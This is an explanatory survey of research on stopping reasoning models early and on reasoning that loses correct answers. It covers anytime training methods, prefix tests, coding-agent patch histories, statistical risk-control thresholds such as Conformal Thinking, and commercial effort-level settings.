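The full method beat GRPO by an average of 3.0 percentage points across the budgets. A version that rewarded the thinking only at 8,000 tokens beat GRPO by 1.9 points. That version still trained the model to answer from partial reasoning at all four budgets and used the new baseline, so most of the gain came from these two changes. Random budgets for thinking added the other 1.1 points. A 7-billion-parameter model improved by up to about 5 points across budgets, although its accuracy at the largest budget varied a lot during training.

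### The ideal summariser

Qi and colleagues also argue that training for random budgets should help the final answer. Their argument assumes an ideal summariser, which always extracts the best possible answer from the reasoning so far:

1. A longer piece of reasoning contains the shorter one. An ideal summariser can ignore the extra text, so on average its answer is at least as good.
2. None of the average scores at smaller budgets then exceeds the final one, and neither does their weighted average. So *J*_anytime ≤ *J*.
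3. No score is negative, so *J*_anytime is at least as large as its last term, *P*ₘ*J*. So *J* ≤ *J*_anytime / *P*ₘ.

These bounds can be far apart. With four equally likely budgets, an anytime score of 0.2 means the final accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The first step is the weak one because the summariser has to choose which answer to keep without the correct solution to check against. The reasoning might contain the right answer at 4,000 tokens and a convincing wrong one at 8,000. A trained model has no guaranteed way to rank its answers, and the third row of the earlier table shows the result of a bad choice. Qi and colleagues note that good results at every budget are a stronger requirement than a high average over budgets.

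### Telling the model its budget

Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, revised the method in three main ways. Their model receives its budget as an input before it starts. During training, problems it already solves well get smaller budgets, and problems it solves about half the time come up most often. A progress reward adds a bonus when more reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one and subtracts the same amount when it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

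They wanted the progress reward to discourage the loss of correct answers, but much of its effect cancels out. If *r*ⱼ is the score at cut *j* and λ sets the size of the bonus, the reward there is *r*ⱼ + λ(*r*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ₋₁), with *r*₀ = 0. Averaged over *M* cuts, the differences add up to the last score alone:

(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_M + λ*r*_M) / *M*.

With their value of λ = 0.3, the reasoning in the earlier table that finds the answer and then loses it still gets a total reward of 0.50, more than the 0.325 now given to the reasoning that finds it late. The penalty does lower the reward at the cut where the answer is lost, so it can still guide training there.

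The revised method did better than AnytimeReasoner at every budget they tested. These are the results on competition maths problems for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Token budget | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnytimeReasoner | 48.6% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 70.1% |
| Revised method | 52.7% | 61.5% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

Rahman and colleagues also report a gain of 8.3 percentage points on AIME at two of the three budgets, but their AIME set has only 24 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers. At 1,024 tokens, the improvement on competition maths was about 3 points for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

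This is closer to a contract algorithm because the model has to know its budget beforehand, whereas AnytimeReasoner can be stopped without notice. Neither paper tests requests to hurry or updates to the problem. Wu and colleagues suggest training on simulated interruptions of all these kinds, with penalties for leakage, panic and self-doubt, but leave this to future work.

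## When further reasoning loses a correct answer

Suppose a user makes a reasoning model answer each of 100 questions after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and 60 of the answers are right. If the user allows 4,000 tokens instead, the model corrects 15 wrong answers but replaces 10 right ones with wrong ones, so 65 are right. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, even though the model loses one in six of its earlier correct answers. A system that kept every right answer it had found would get 75 right.

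An accuracy curve for these questions shows only the rise from 60 to 65. To find the correct answers that were lost, researchers have to track the answer to each question as the reasoning gets longer. Jazbec and colleagues did this for image networks when they tested conditional monotonicity.

### Forcing an answer after every step

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, use a prefix test, where a prefix is the part of the reasoning written up to some point:

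1. The model reasons about a question until it stops by itself.
2. The researchers split the reasoning into steps at the line breaks.
3. After each step, and also before the first one, they add the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and make the model answer.
4. They compare each answer with the known solution.

If the model reaches a correct answer at some point and is still correct at the end, the extra reasoning is called verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but does no other harm. If the model reaches a correct answer but ends with a wrong one, the extra reasoning is called harmful overthinking. The harmful rate is the share of all questions on which harmful overthinking occurs.

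They tested two models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The last column is the harmful rate divided by the share of questions that the model got right at some point:

| Model and test | Right at the end | Right at some point | Harmful rate | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 28% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% | 24% |
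| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% | 36% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% | 46% |

The rates were lower for most of the models that reason about images as well as text. These are the harmful rates on four sets of questions about diagrams, photographs and visual maths:

| Model | AI2D | VMCBench | MathVista | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
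| MM-Eureka | 5.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0% | 9.2% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 13.7% |
| R1-VL | 7.8% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 12.3% |

On MathVision, a harder set of maths problems with images, R1-VL would have scored 23.3 percentage points higher if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. This gain equals the harmful rate by definition, so it is not separate evidence of harm. Both measure the share of questions that the model got right at some point but finally answered wrongly. Nobody can use this as a stopping rule, because it requires knowing the right answers.

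Caldarella and colleagues also had another language model sort 4,842 harmful traces by the kind of error. Most involved a misread image or a mistake in logic, and calculation errors were not the most common kind for any model on any test. In one trace, the question was which animal would decrease if gulls disappeared. The model first answered krill, which was correct, but then changed its answer to herring, although according to its explanation herring would increase.

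### Whether the correct answer was a lucky guess

The prefix test counts a correct answer at any point in the reasoning, even a lucky guess. Suppose a program guesses at random among four options ten times, and the tenth guess is its final answer. That answer has a 75% chance of being wrong, and there is a 92% chance that at least one of the nine earlier guesses is right. The program would therefore have a harmful rate of 69% without doing any reasoning. Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, so there were many chances for a lucky guess.

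Caldarella and colleagues address the possibility of lucky guesses by comparing question formats. Guessing correctly is easier with a short list of options, so luck should produce more losses on multiple-choice questions. They found the opposite with the image models. Of the questions a model got right at some point, it later lost 24% of the free-form ones and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. This is good evidence against pure guessing, but the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. For example, the free-form questions may have been harder, giving the reasoning more opportunities to go wrong.

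Models often change their answer briefly while reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence. On maths problems with numerical answers, the answer changed about 8 times per problem, or about 2 times counting only changes that lasted for several sentences. These counts include changes from one wrong answer to another, but they show that a test at every step can easily catch an answer the model would have dropped a sentence later.

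A better check is to ask for many answers at the same point. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six models and 963 questions. For each question, they generated 16 pieces of reasoning, stopped each about every 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at every stop. They then compared the most accurate stop with the end of the same reasoning. Accuracy at the end was lower by these amounts:

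| Test | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 12.4 points |
| GPQA | 17.0 points |
| Average of the four | 9.0 points |

One lucky answer now changes the accuracy at a stop by only a sixteenth. Luck still affects the result, because the method picks the highest of many noisy measurements. If the true chance of a right answer were 50% at each of 20 stops, the best stop would typically measure about 73%, and the reasoning would seem to have lost 23 percentage points even though the true accuracy had not changed.

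The measured effect shrinks as the number of answers per stop increases. Guan, Li and colleagues recalculated the average fall with fewer answers and got 11.1 points with 4, 9.9 with 8 and 9.3 with 12, compared with 9.0 with 16. These figures closely fit the formula 7.0 + 8.2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of answers. If the pattern continues, a fall of about 7 points would remain with unlimited answers, so most of the measured loss is probably real.

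GPQA has the largest fall even though it is the multiple-choice test, the reverse of the pattern Caldarella and colleagues found. One possible reason is that reasoning can favour one of the four options for a while on weak grounds. If that option is correct, all 16 answers would agree and be right, but repeated sampling can't show whether the reasoning justified them.

Different attempts at the same question also lose the correct answer at different points. Accuracy was 72% when every attempt ran to the end, about 76% when all 16 attempts at a question shared the best single token limit, and about 81% when each attempt stopped at its own best point.

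### Coding agents that undo a correct fix

Programming allows a cleaner test because nobody has to force an answer. A coding agent edits a software project's files, so their current state is its answer. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the agent's changes, called a patch, after every step. They later ran each version through the official tests of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The agents never saw these tests, and a patch is unlikely to pass them by luck.

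The table covers the runs that reached a correct patch at some point:

| Model and test set | Stayed correct | Broke, then repaired | Broke, and ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

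The final losses of 1% to 8% are much smaller than the 24% to 46% in the prefix test on science and maths questions. One likely reason is that most steps after the first correct patch don't change the program. In successful runs, agents spent 48% to 63% of these steps on checks such as running tests, and in most settings only 2% to 6% on further edits to the source code.

The middle column also matters to anyone who may interrupt the agent. Laguna-XS.2 broke a correct patch in 39% of its Multilingual runs and later repaired most of those patches. A user who stopped it between the break and the repair would have received a broken program, even in a run that counts as a success.

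### Cutting reasoning short and forcing it to continue

Reasoning past a settled answer can lose a correct one, but *VERS* (2026) found that it corrected more answers than it spoiled in a test of 387 questions. The paper treated an answer as settled when the model gave the same one at four paragraph breaks in a row, which typically took about 540 tokens. The model was right 49.4% of the time when it had to stop there and answer, and 53.2% of the time when it continued as normal, which took another 2,388 tokens on average.

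Caldarella and colleagues also tried stopping their image models once the answer had stayed the same for two steps. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. A wrong answer can also stay the same for two steps, and stopping then prevents the model from returning to the right one.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced a model to reason past its own stopping point. Each time the model tried to finish, they blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". In one test on school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens.

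This fall does not show that ordinary reasoning gets worse as it continues. By the end, the models had written many times more than they would have without the inserted words, and their training may have included little text like this. The three models were also small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters). A later section covers inverse scaling, a separate finding that larger reasoning budgets lower accuracy on certain tasks.

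Ghosal and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning makes the answers more varied. They illustrate this with a model whose answers follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and a reward that is another bell curve with mean *μ*ᵣ and variance *σ*ᵣ². The expected reward is

exp(−(*μ*ᵣ − *μ*)² / (2(*σ*ᵣ² + *σ*²))) / √(2π(*σ*ᵣ² + *σ*²)).

If the two means are 2 apart and *σ*ᵣ² is 1, the expected reward is 0.07 when *σ*² is 0.25, 0.12 when it is 3, and 0.07 when it is 24. Some variety helps because more answers land near the best one, but too much makes most answers miss it. In one of the three models, the measured variety of answers rose with each added "Wait". This fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as the model reacting to "Wait" as a hint that its answer was wrong.

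Telling a model once to continue reasoning can help. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) studied models that reasoned less when the prompt contained a lot of additional text. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of their reasoning improved the accuracy of both models tested on difficult maths problems.

### What the Anytime Index hides

The Anytime Index of Zhang and colleagues is the area under the curve of best scores so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *b*₁, …, *b*_T be the budgets, *Q**ₜ the best score at any budget up to *b*ₜ, and *Q*ₘₐₓ the highest score that any of the compared methods can reach. The index is

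Σ ½(*Q**ₜ + *Q**ₜ₊₁)(*b*ₜ₊₁ − *b*ₜ) / ((*b*_T − *b*₁) × *Q*ₘₐₓ).

Here are two made-up models, with *Q*ₘₐₓ set to 100%:

| | 400 tokens | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | Anytime Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Model B | 40% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 0.52 |

Model A has the higher index because it reaches 60% accuracy sooner, and the formula keeps using 60% after A's accuracy falls. But after 1,600 tokens, A is right only half as often as B.

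The published results contain similar cases. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell at some point as its budget grew, and its index was 54.4 out of 100. Adding examples of good and bad reasoning to the prompt raised its final accuracy from 32.0% to 38.9% but lowered the index to 52.9. With another prompting method, GPT-OSS-20B ended at 21.0% accuracy on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing, but still had an index of 56.7.

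A high index therefore gives no guarantee to a user who may stop the model at any moment.

### Keeping the best answer requires a checker

A system can prevent these losses if it saves its answers and can recognise a correct one. In the example of 100 questions, it would keep the original 60 correct answers and add the 15 new ones, for a total of 75. If it can't recognise correct answers, it has to choose between the old and new answers on the 25 questions where only one is right. Always choosing the new answer gives a total of 65. Choosing with a confidence score that is right 80% of the time would give 70, but would still lose about 2 of the original 60.

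This is the recognisable quality that Zilberstein listed, and it depends on the task:

| Task | What a program can check while the model runs | What keeping the best answer ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | The system never loses a valid proof |
| Trip plan | The listed requirements | The number of requirements met never falls |
| Code with unit tests | The behaviour that the tests cover | The number of tests passed never falls |
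| Solving an equation | The solution, by substituting it | The system never loses a valid solution |
| Multiple-choice science | Usually only the model's confidence | Nothing about correctness |

Formal proofs are the clearest case in which a system can avoid losing a correct answer. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so the system can save the first proof that passes and keep it whatever later reasoning produces. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. There is also no guarantee until the proof is complete, so a user who stops the system a minute earlier may get nothing.

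Unit tests, which check whether parts of a program produce the expected results, give weaker protection. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 914 failed runs in which coding agents had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, the agent made an edit that closely resembled the reference solution and later overwrote or damaged that edit. In 5 of these 97 runs, the earlier edit was identical to the reference, and all 5 edits passed the full tests when the researchers resubmitted them.

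This shows that saving the edits could have made the runs succeed, but Kim and colleagues identified those edits by comparing them with the reference solution, which an agent doesn't have. They then tried a method that relies on agreement between parallel attempts instead. It raised GPT-5's success rate by 3.0 percentage points on 500 tasks, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

A patch that passes an agent's own tests may still be wrong, so saving the first one that passes could lock in a mistake that the agent would have corrected later. Seed-OSS, for example, produced an average of 3.6 different patches up to and including a correct one. Better tests reduce this risk, but only for the behaviour they cover.

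If no checker exists, a system can make several independent attempts at a problem and return the most common answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that with a total of 16,000 tokens, this gave up to 22% higher accuracy than extending a single attempt. But additional attempts can also replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. If two of the first three attempts are right and the next two repeat the third's wrong answer, the correct answer loses by three votes to two.

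## Statistical guarantees for stopping early

A system that can't check its answers has to use a signal such as the model's confidence to decide when to stop. A confident answer may still be wrong, but a developer can measure how often this happens on questions with known answers and choose a stopping rule that keeps the rate low. Risk control is a way of choosing the rule so that, with a stated probability, the average error stays below a set level.

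### Setting a threshold from labelled questions

Suppose the software makes the model answer at intervals and returns the answer if the model's confidence score reaches a threshold, much as BranchyNet does at its exits. Otherwise the model continues reasoning.

The developer has to measure how often each threshold leads to wrong answers, because a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the answer is right 90% of the time. They run the model on a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers, and count how often stopping at each threshold would have given a wrong answer. Here are made-up results for 500 questions. The developer will accept wrong early answers on at most 10% of all questions.

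| Threshold | Wrong early answers | Measured risk | Risk plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 1% | 5.8% |
| 0.90 | 15 | 3% | 7.8% |
| 0.85 | 25 | 5% | 9.8% |
| 0.80 | 40 | 8% | 12.8% |

A threshold of 0.80 meets the target on these questions, but another 500 questions might give 11%. The correction in the last column allows for this. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of *n* independent measurements between 0 and 1. The chance that this average falls short of the true mean by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*nt*²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for *t* gives

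true risk ≤ measured risk + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. At 90% confidence, δ is 0.1 and the correction for 500 questions is 0.048, so the developer should choose 0.85. The correction is about 0.15 for 50 questions and 0.03 for 1,000.

With 50 questions, this method can't approve any threshold for a target below 15%, even a threshold that produced no errors. An exact binomial test needs far less data. It calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true risk were above the target. To approve an error-free threshold for a 5% target at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound needs 600 questions and the exact test needs 59.

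The bound holds for a threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries 100 thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to pick one that looks good only by chance. Dividing δ among the thresholds accounts for this, but raises the correction for 50 questions from 0.15 to 0.26. Learn-then-Test can avoid the larger correction by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe threshold only if it approves the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ.

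### Conformal Thinking

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to reasoning models using two thresholds. The model returns an answer when its confidence reaches the upper threshold. On a problem that is too hard, it may never reach that threshold and would use its whole budget, so the lower threshold ends the attempt when confidence isn't rising fast enough.

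A constant lower threshold would give up only when confidence fell. Wang and colleagues instead use an S-shaped curve that rises with the number of tokens ω used so far, out of a budget of *B*:

λ₋ = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*c*(ω − *sB*))).

The curve runs from *l* to *u*, with *c* setting its steepness and *s* setting the position of its midpoint. Suppose *l* is 0, *u* is 0.9, *c* is 0.001, *s* is 0.5 and the budget is 10,000 tokens. The model then needs a confidence of 0.02 after 1,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. If its confidence stays at 0.4, the system gives up after about 4,800 tokens.

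The upper and lower thresholds each have their own loss. The upper loss is 1 if the system stops at a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. When the system gives up, the lower loss is the share of answers from that step to the end of the budget that would have been right. If four of ten such answers would have been right, the loss is 0.4.

The lower loss penalizes giving up only lightly on problems that the model solves late. If only the last tenth of the remaining answers would have been right, the loss from giving up is 0.1, even though the final answer would have been correct. In the extreme case, the system could give up on half of all questions in this way and still meet a 5% limit on this loss.

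The guarantee is

P(*R*(λ₊, *c*) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where *R* is the true average loss under the chosen settings and ε is the target. The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. At 90% confidence, up to one calibration set in ten may lead to settings whose true risk is above the target. The proof also assumes that the risk moves in only one direction as a threshold changes, which Wang and colleagues say they could verify rigorously only with large samples.

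Often several settings pass. The method then picks the one that wastes the least reasoning on the calibration set, for example by stopping soonest after the first correct answer.

### How well the thresholds held up

The main test used Qwen3-8B and 1,011 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. Wang and colleagues drew 50 problems at random for calibration, measured the risk on other problems, and repeated this 40 times. The correction kept the risk consistently below the target. Without it, the average risk was acceptable, but many individual draws exceeded the target.

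The benefit of the lower threshold depended on how many of the problems the model could solve. When it could solve three-quarters of them, the upper threshold alone produced most of the savings. When it could solve half or fewer, many runs never reached the confidence needed to stop, and adding the lower threshold saved tokens with similar accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also calibrated on problems with short reasoning and tested on problems with long reasoning. The lower threshold no longer controlled its risk reliably, because its curve depends on the expected length. The upper threshold still controlled its risk for every signal except a plain token count. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that rules based on length stopped controlling their errors when the test questions needed a different amount of reasoning, while rules based on uncertainty did better.

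The corrected thresholds still kept the risk below the target when calibrated on maths and tested on science, or the reverse, although the guarantee doesn't cover such a change. The large correction for 50 problems probably helped, because it leaves a wide margin for error.

That margin has drawbacks. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) found that with 50 calibration problems, Conformal Thinking often had no usable threshold for strict targets. When they applied its thresholds from AIME to other models and datasets, the thresholds were often too cautious, so the models used more tokens than necessary.

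### Agreeing with the full answer

An earlier method, *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), controls a different error. It trains simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's current answer matches the one it would give after its full reasoning, then uses Learn-then-Test to set the stopping threshold. Calibration doesn't require known correct answers, because the developer only compares the model's early answers with its final ones.

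In one example, a model reached the correct answer at step 38 of 48, when the predicted chance of agreement was 0.72. The prediction fell to 0.48 when the model began checking its work, then rose to 0.99 when the model returned to the same answer at step 41.

After calibration on 450 maths and science questions, the method used up to 60% fewer thinking tokens on 50 others from the same collection, without lowering accuracy. On three other test sets, it saved at most 20%. A version that predicted correctness instead of agreement was overconfident, partly because the model could never solve some of the test problems.

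This guarantee counts a stop as successful if the model gives the same wrong answer it would have given later. It also counts a stop as an error if the early answer was right and further reasoning would have replaced it with a wrong one, as in the harmful overthinking described earlier.

### Comparison with a fixed budget

A stopping rule can save many tokens compared with full reasoning and still do worse than giving every question the same token limit. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, tested this in 15 combinations of model and task. They measured the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right and early stopping gets wrong, and used the exact binomial test to keep that share below 5% with 95% confidence.

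Under the learned rule, the model gives an answer at up to 14 points in its reasoning. The rule uses features such as the model's confidence and how long its answer has stayed the same to estimate whether stopping is safe. In one problem, two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model must find how old the second person will be in ten years. It answered 99 at first, then 112 after 256 tokens and 119 after 384. It reached the correct answer, 109, after 512 tokens and then reasoned for another 548.

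The table shows the tokens saved with Qwen3-32B. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Task | Fixed budget | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 | 18.3% | 28.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| GPQA | 4.7% | 19.2% |

Over all 15 combinations, the fixed budget saved 20.5% on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%. The fixed budget did well on MMLU-Pro partly because the models get many of those questions wrong even with full reasoning, and stopping early on them loses nothing by this measure. It did badly on GPQA because some correct answers settle only after 6,000 or 7,000 tokens, so a safe limit has to be high.

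Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence, did worse. Four such rules, certified together, saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. The choice of statistical test mattered even more. Replacing the exact test with Hoeffding's bound cut the learned rule's average saving from 22.7% to 0.9%.

The exact test leaves less margin for error when the questions change. Dong and colleagues certified each rule on one task and then used it unchanged on another. Both the fixed budget and the learned rule exceeded the 5% risk target in 18 of 44 task pairs, mostly when the new task needed longer reasoning. In the worst case, a budget certified on GSM8K lost 50.8% of the questions in MATH-500. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk back below 5% in every pair.

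### How many of the early answers may be wrong

Conformal Thinking defines the upper risk as a share of all questions, including those on which the system never stops early. With a limit of 5%, the system may give 50 wrong early answers on 1,000 questions. If it stops early on only 200 of them, a quarter of its early answers may be wrong.

Giving up on problems can also raise the share of wrong answers among those that remain. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the lower threshold withholds 45 right answers and only 1 wrong one, then 9 of the remaining 54 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 10% to about 17%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but expect it only when the new questions differ so much from the calibration set that the lower threshold stops working.

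Dong and colleagues' bound limits only the errors that early stopping adds, because their measure leaves out questions that full reasoning gets wrong. On MMLU-Pro, one of their smaller models answered 58.9% of questions correctly with full reasoning and 57.3% with the learned rule. The rule met its 5% target, although more than 42% of its answers were wrong.

### Ruling out rare failures

An error rate of 5% may be acceptable in a homework helper, but a dangerous failure has to be much rarer. If failures happen at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of *p* at 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 0.05:

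| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. Hoeffding's bound would require about 1.5 million trials even with no failures. The trials also have to resemble real use, and a developer who changes the model or the threshold in response to a failure has to run new trials.

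The losses described so far treat all wrong answers alike. A designer can give dangerous errors a separate loss and a stricter target, but this requires enough labelled examples of the situations where those errors occur.

### The case for an average guarantee

Defenders of risk control can point out that a threshold set by hand has the same weaknesses and no bound. With risk control, a user chooses an error rate, which is easier to understand than a score whose meaning varies between models and tasks. In answer to the concern about broken guarantees, Wang and colleagues write that a change in the questions tends to break every guarantee of this kind, including theirs.

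Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* that, without unrealistic assumptions, a useful stopping rule can't offer the stronger guarantee of controlling the error for every input.

These are good arguments for an online service that answers many similar questions, where a wrong answer does little harm. The operator still has to check that the bound holds. The answers don't show what was lost by stopping early, because the model never finished reasoning. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend regularly letting the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers, and recalibrating if the risk is too high. Where a wrong answer would do serious harm, they advise keeping full reasoning available.

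### When someone else sets the deadline

Risk control covers stops that the system chooses, but a deadline can force a stop while confidence is still low. Suppose that after 2,000 tokens, a model has passed its confidence threshold on 300 of 1,000 questions, and 15 of those answers are wrong. If a deadline then forces it to answer the other 700, which the calibration did not cover, it might get 420 of them wrong.

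A certified fixed budget comes closer to what a user with a deadline needs. The proof by Dong and colleagues simultaneously covers all the budgets that pass the test. If every tested budget from 4,000 tokens upwards passes, a user can impose any of them without warning and the 5% bound still applies. If the deadline falls between two tested budgets, the software can discard the tokens beyond the shorter budget and answer from the rest. It must also leave time for the model to write the answer.

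This works only if the deadline doesn't depend on the question. A driving system may have the least time in the most complicated scenes, and a bound averaged over all scenes doesn't apply to those. The guarantee also doesn't cover deadlines earlier than the shortest certified budget. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA, the certified budgets saved less than 5% of the tokens, so they would cover only interruptions that come late in the reasoning.

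Some newer tests stay valid however often the system checks the signal, but they limit false alarms about a rising signal rather than wrong answers. In the test by Lee and colleagues, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly bets that the signal will be above its own slow-moving average. The system stops when the gambler reaches 10 units. If the signal has no tendency to rise, the chance of ever getting there is at most 10%. The test needs no calibration set. But a model that grows steadily more confident in a wrong answer produces a real rise in the signal, so stopping there doesn't count as a false alarm. To strictly limit wrong answers, Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step.

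*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a method that samples responses repeatedly and certifies an answer once there is enough evidence that the model gives it more often than some threshold, for example half the time. The probability of ever certifying an answer that doesn't exceed the threshold is at most a chosen level. The method may still certify a wrong answer if the model usually gives that answer.

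*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds how often a model fails on a single prompt. The method samples repeated responses, marks each one as acceptable or not, and estimates the failure rate with a margin of error that is valid whenever sampling stops. At 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.22 after 50 responses and 0.05 after 1,000. A user with a deadline is unlikely to have time for 50 complete responses, and someone or something has to judge each one.

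### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer if the deadline arrives before its confidence reaches the threshold. In the example with 1,000 questions, it would return the 300 confident answers, 15 of them wrong, and use a fallback for the other 700.

Part of the guarantee extends to imposed deadlines. The system would have returned the same wrong early answers without a deadline, so imposing one can't raise the share of all questions that get them, even if the deadline depends on the question. The error rate among the returned answers can still be high. With a 5% bound, up to 50 of the 1,000 questions may get a wrong early answer, and if only 100 answers are ready by the deadline, half of them could be wrong.

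Ringel and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for this case. Their rule limits the share of questions answered by time *t* on which stopping early loses a correct answer, and the limit holds for every *t* from the first possible stop. They tested it with a limit of 10% on a language model that reads a long document and chooses one of four answers. A rule that limited only the average loss over all questions let the earliest answers exceed 10%, because later answers brought the average down. The stronger rule kept the loss below 10% at every point. A user could therefore impose a deadline and accept only the answers ready by then, as long as the deadline doesn't depend on the question.

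Declining can leave most questions unanswered. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small classifier to estimate the chance that a model's final answer will be right, and stopped the model when this chance fell below the value of a fallback. On olympiad problems, the accuracy of the answers rose sharply when the system declined 90% of the time:

| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy when declining 90% |
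|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 91% |

Even then, more than a third of Phi-3's remaining answers were wrong. The proofs by Davidov and colleagues assume perfect estimates of the chance of success. Their classifier predicts whether the answer will be right if the model continues, but a user at a deadline needs to know whether the current answer is right.

The system still needs to respond in time to the questions it declines. Passing a question to a human expert doesn't help if the deadline is two seconds away. A car needs a safe fallback, such as Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectories, and calibrating a threshold on labelled questions doesn't show that the fallback is ready or safe.

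## The safety of partial outputs from deployed systems

The stopping rules in the previous section need test data and a way to read the model's confidence. Most users of commercial models have simpler controls. They can set the amount of reasoning beforehand or press a button while the model is working.

### Choosing the amount of reasoning beforehand

OpenAI offers effort levels from "none" to "max", although each model supports only some of them. Anthropic's levels run from "low" to "max". Anthropic says that several of its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an error if a developer tries to set a thinking budget in tokens.

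The user chooses a level before the model starts, which is like setting a contract, but the level doesn't fix a running time. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* calls its levels "relative guidelines" rather than strict token guarantees. Even a budget in tokens may be approximate. Google's interface reference describes the thinking budget as an upper limit, but Google warns in its developer guide that a model might "overflow or underflow" it. One developer complained in a forum post, *thinkingLevel*, that Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes wrote more than 60,000 thinking tokens on trivial prompts at the low level.

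Suppose a user needs an answer within 30 seconds from a model that writes 100 tokens per second. At low effort the model usually uses 1,500 tokens, but occasionally it needs 6,000, which takes a minute. A hard cap of 3,000 tokens makes it stop on time, but it may then cut off the longer responses before they contain any answer. No effort level guarantees an answer by the deadline, so the user may have to choose between enforcing the deadline and waiting for the answer.

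The companies promise even less about quality. OpenAI recommends its second-highest level, "xhigh", only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 has most of its capability at "high", and that gains above that level are uneven and depend on the task. It also advises developers to test every level again when they change models, because the same level can produce a different amount of thinking. Developers therefore have to measure a performance profile for each model they use.

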